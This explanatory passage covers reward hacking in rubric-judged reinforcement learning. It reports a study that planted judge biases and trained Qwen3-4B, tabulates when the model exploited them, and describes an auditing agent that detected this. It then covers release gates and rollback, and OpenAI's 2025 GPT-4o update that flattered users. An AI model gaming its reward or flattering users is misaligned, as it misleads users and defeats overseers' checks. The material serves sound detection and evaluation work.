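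With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, which makes it hard to test a warning system. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by adding known biases to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight runs, one for each combination of four features and two subjects. The table shows when the model began to exploit each bias, defined as the point when the feature had become common in top-scoring answers and the bonus was clearly inflating the reward.

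| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Warm phrases | Never | Step 68 |
| A fixed structure | Step 301 | Never |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

"Never" means not within the run, and the researchers think longer training might have changed that. Features that tended to accompany good answers early in training were exploited sooner, much like the accepted phrases in the arithmetic experiments. Self-praise, which was more common in weak answers, took longest to be exploited.

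Exploitation usually spread fast once it began. In five of the six exploited runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed structure spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the small model to produce.

Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones to find a feature that had become common, then narrowed down when the change began. It flagged all six exploited runs, and its best version dated the start to within 20 steps in five of them. The audit cost about five cents per run.

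Simpler monitors, which read a few answers from 16 points in the run without comparing them, missed three of the six. General coding agents also flagged all six but were usually less accurate about the timing. These results come from complete logs, so they don't show how early the agent would raise an alarm in a live run. The researchers scored the agent only on the six exploited runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

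### Release gates, stopping rules and rollback

A release gate is a set of tests that a new model must pass before it replaces the old one. The gate works as a check only if its questions and its grader are independent of training. Pioneer Agent's gate does not meet this condition when it reuses the judge.

The tests also have to cover the trained task closely. After one of the self-praise runs, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge, the model with the planted bias scored higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5, so an operator who relied on that benchmark would have preferred the damaged model.

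For rare harms, how much a pass shows depends on the size of the test. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By the rule of three, a model that handles all of them safely could still fail on almost 0.6% of similar prompts.

An operator who saves several versions during a run and releases the one with the best test score will overestimate its quality, because luck partly determines which version scores best. The operator can avoid this by testing the chosen version on a separate set of questions, kept unused until the choice is final. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* likewise separates the labels used to design a filter from those used to certify it.

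A stopping rule uses the trusted check to decide when to end a run. Suppose the check grades 500 new outputs every 50 steps, and the model is right 80% of the time. Chance alone will often move the score by 2 or 3 points, so stopping at the first small drop would end many healthy runs. The operator can reduce the noise by using the same held-out questions each time, and can stop only after two drops in a row while the judge's reward is still rising. Waiting longer is risky, given how far the planted biases spread in 100 steps. Between checks, the operator could use the self-internalization gap to decide when to run an extra one.

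To roll back a bad update, the operator needs the weights of the last accepted model. The operator should also remove the training examples selected using the faulty verdicts and correct the judge or the selection rule. Otherwise, the model is likely to learn the same fault in the next round.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

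According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings came from people rather than an AI judge, but they also had a systematic error, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

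The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial measured success partly with the same kind of ratings the new reward used, so it was likely to favour the behaviour the reward had encouraged. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

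The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Engineers changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now treats problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, and has committed to act on testers' impressions even when user trials look good.
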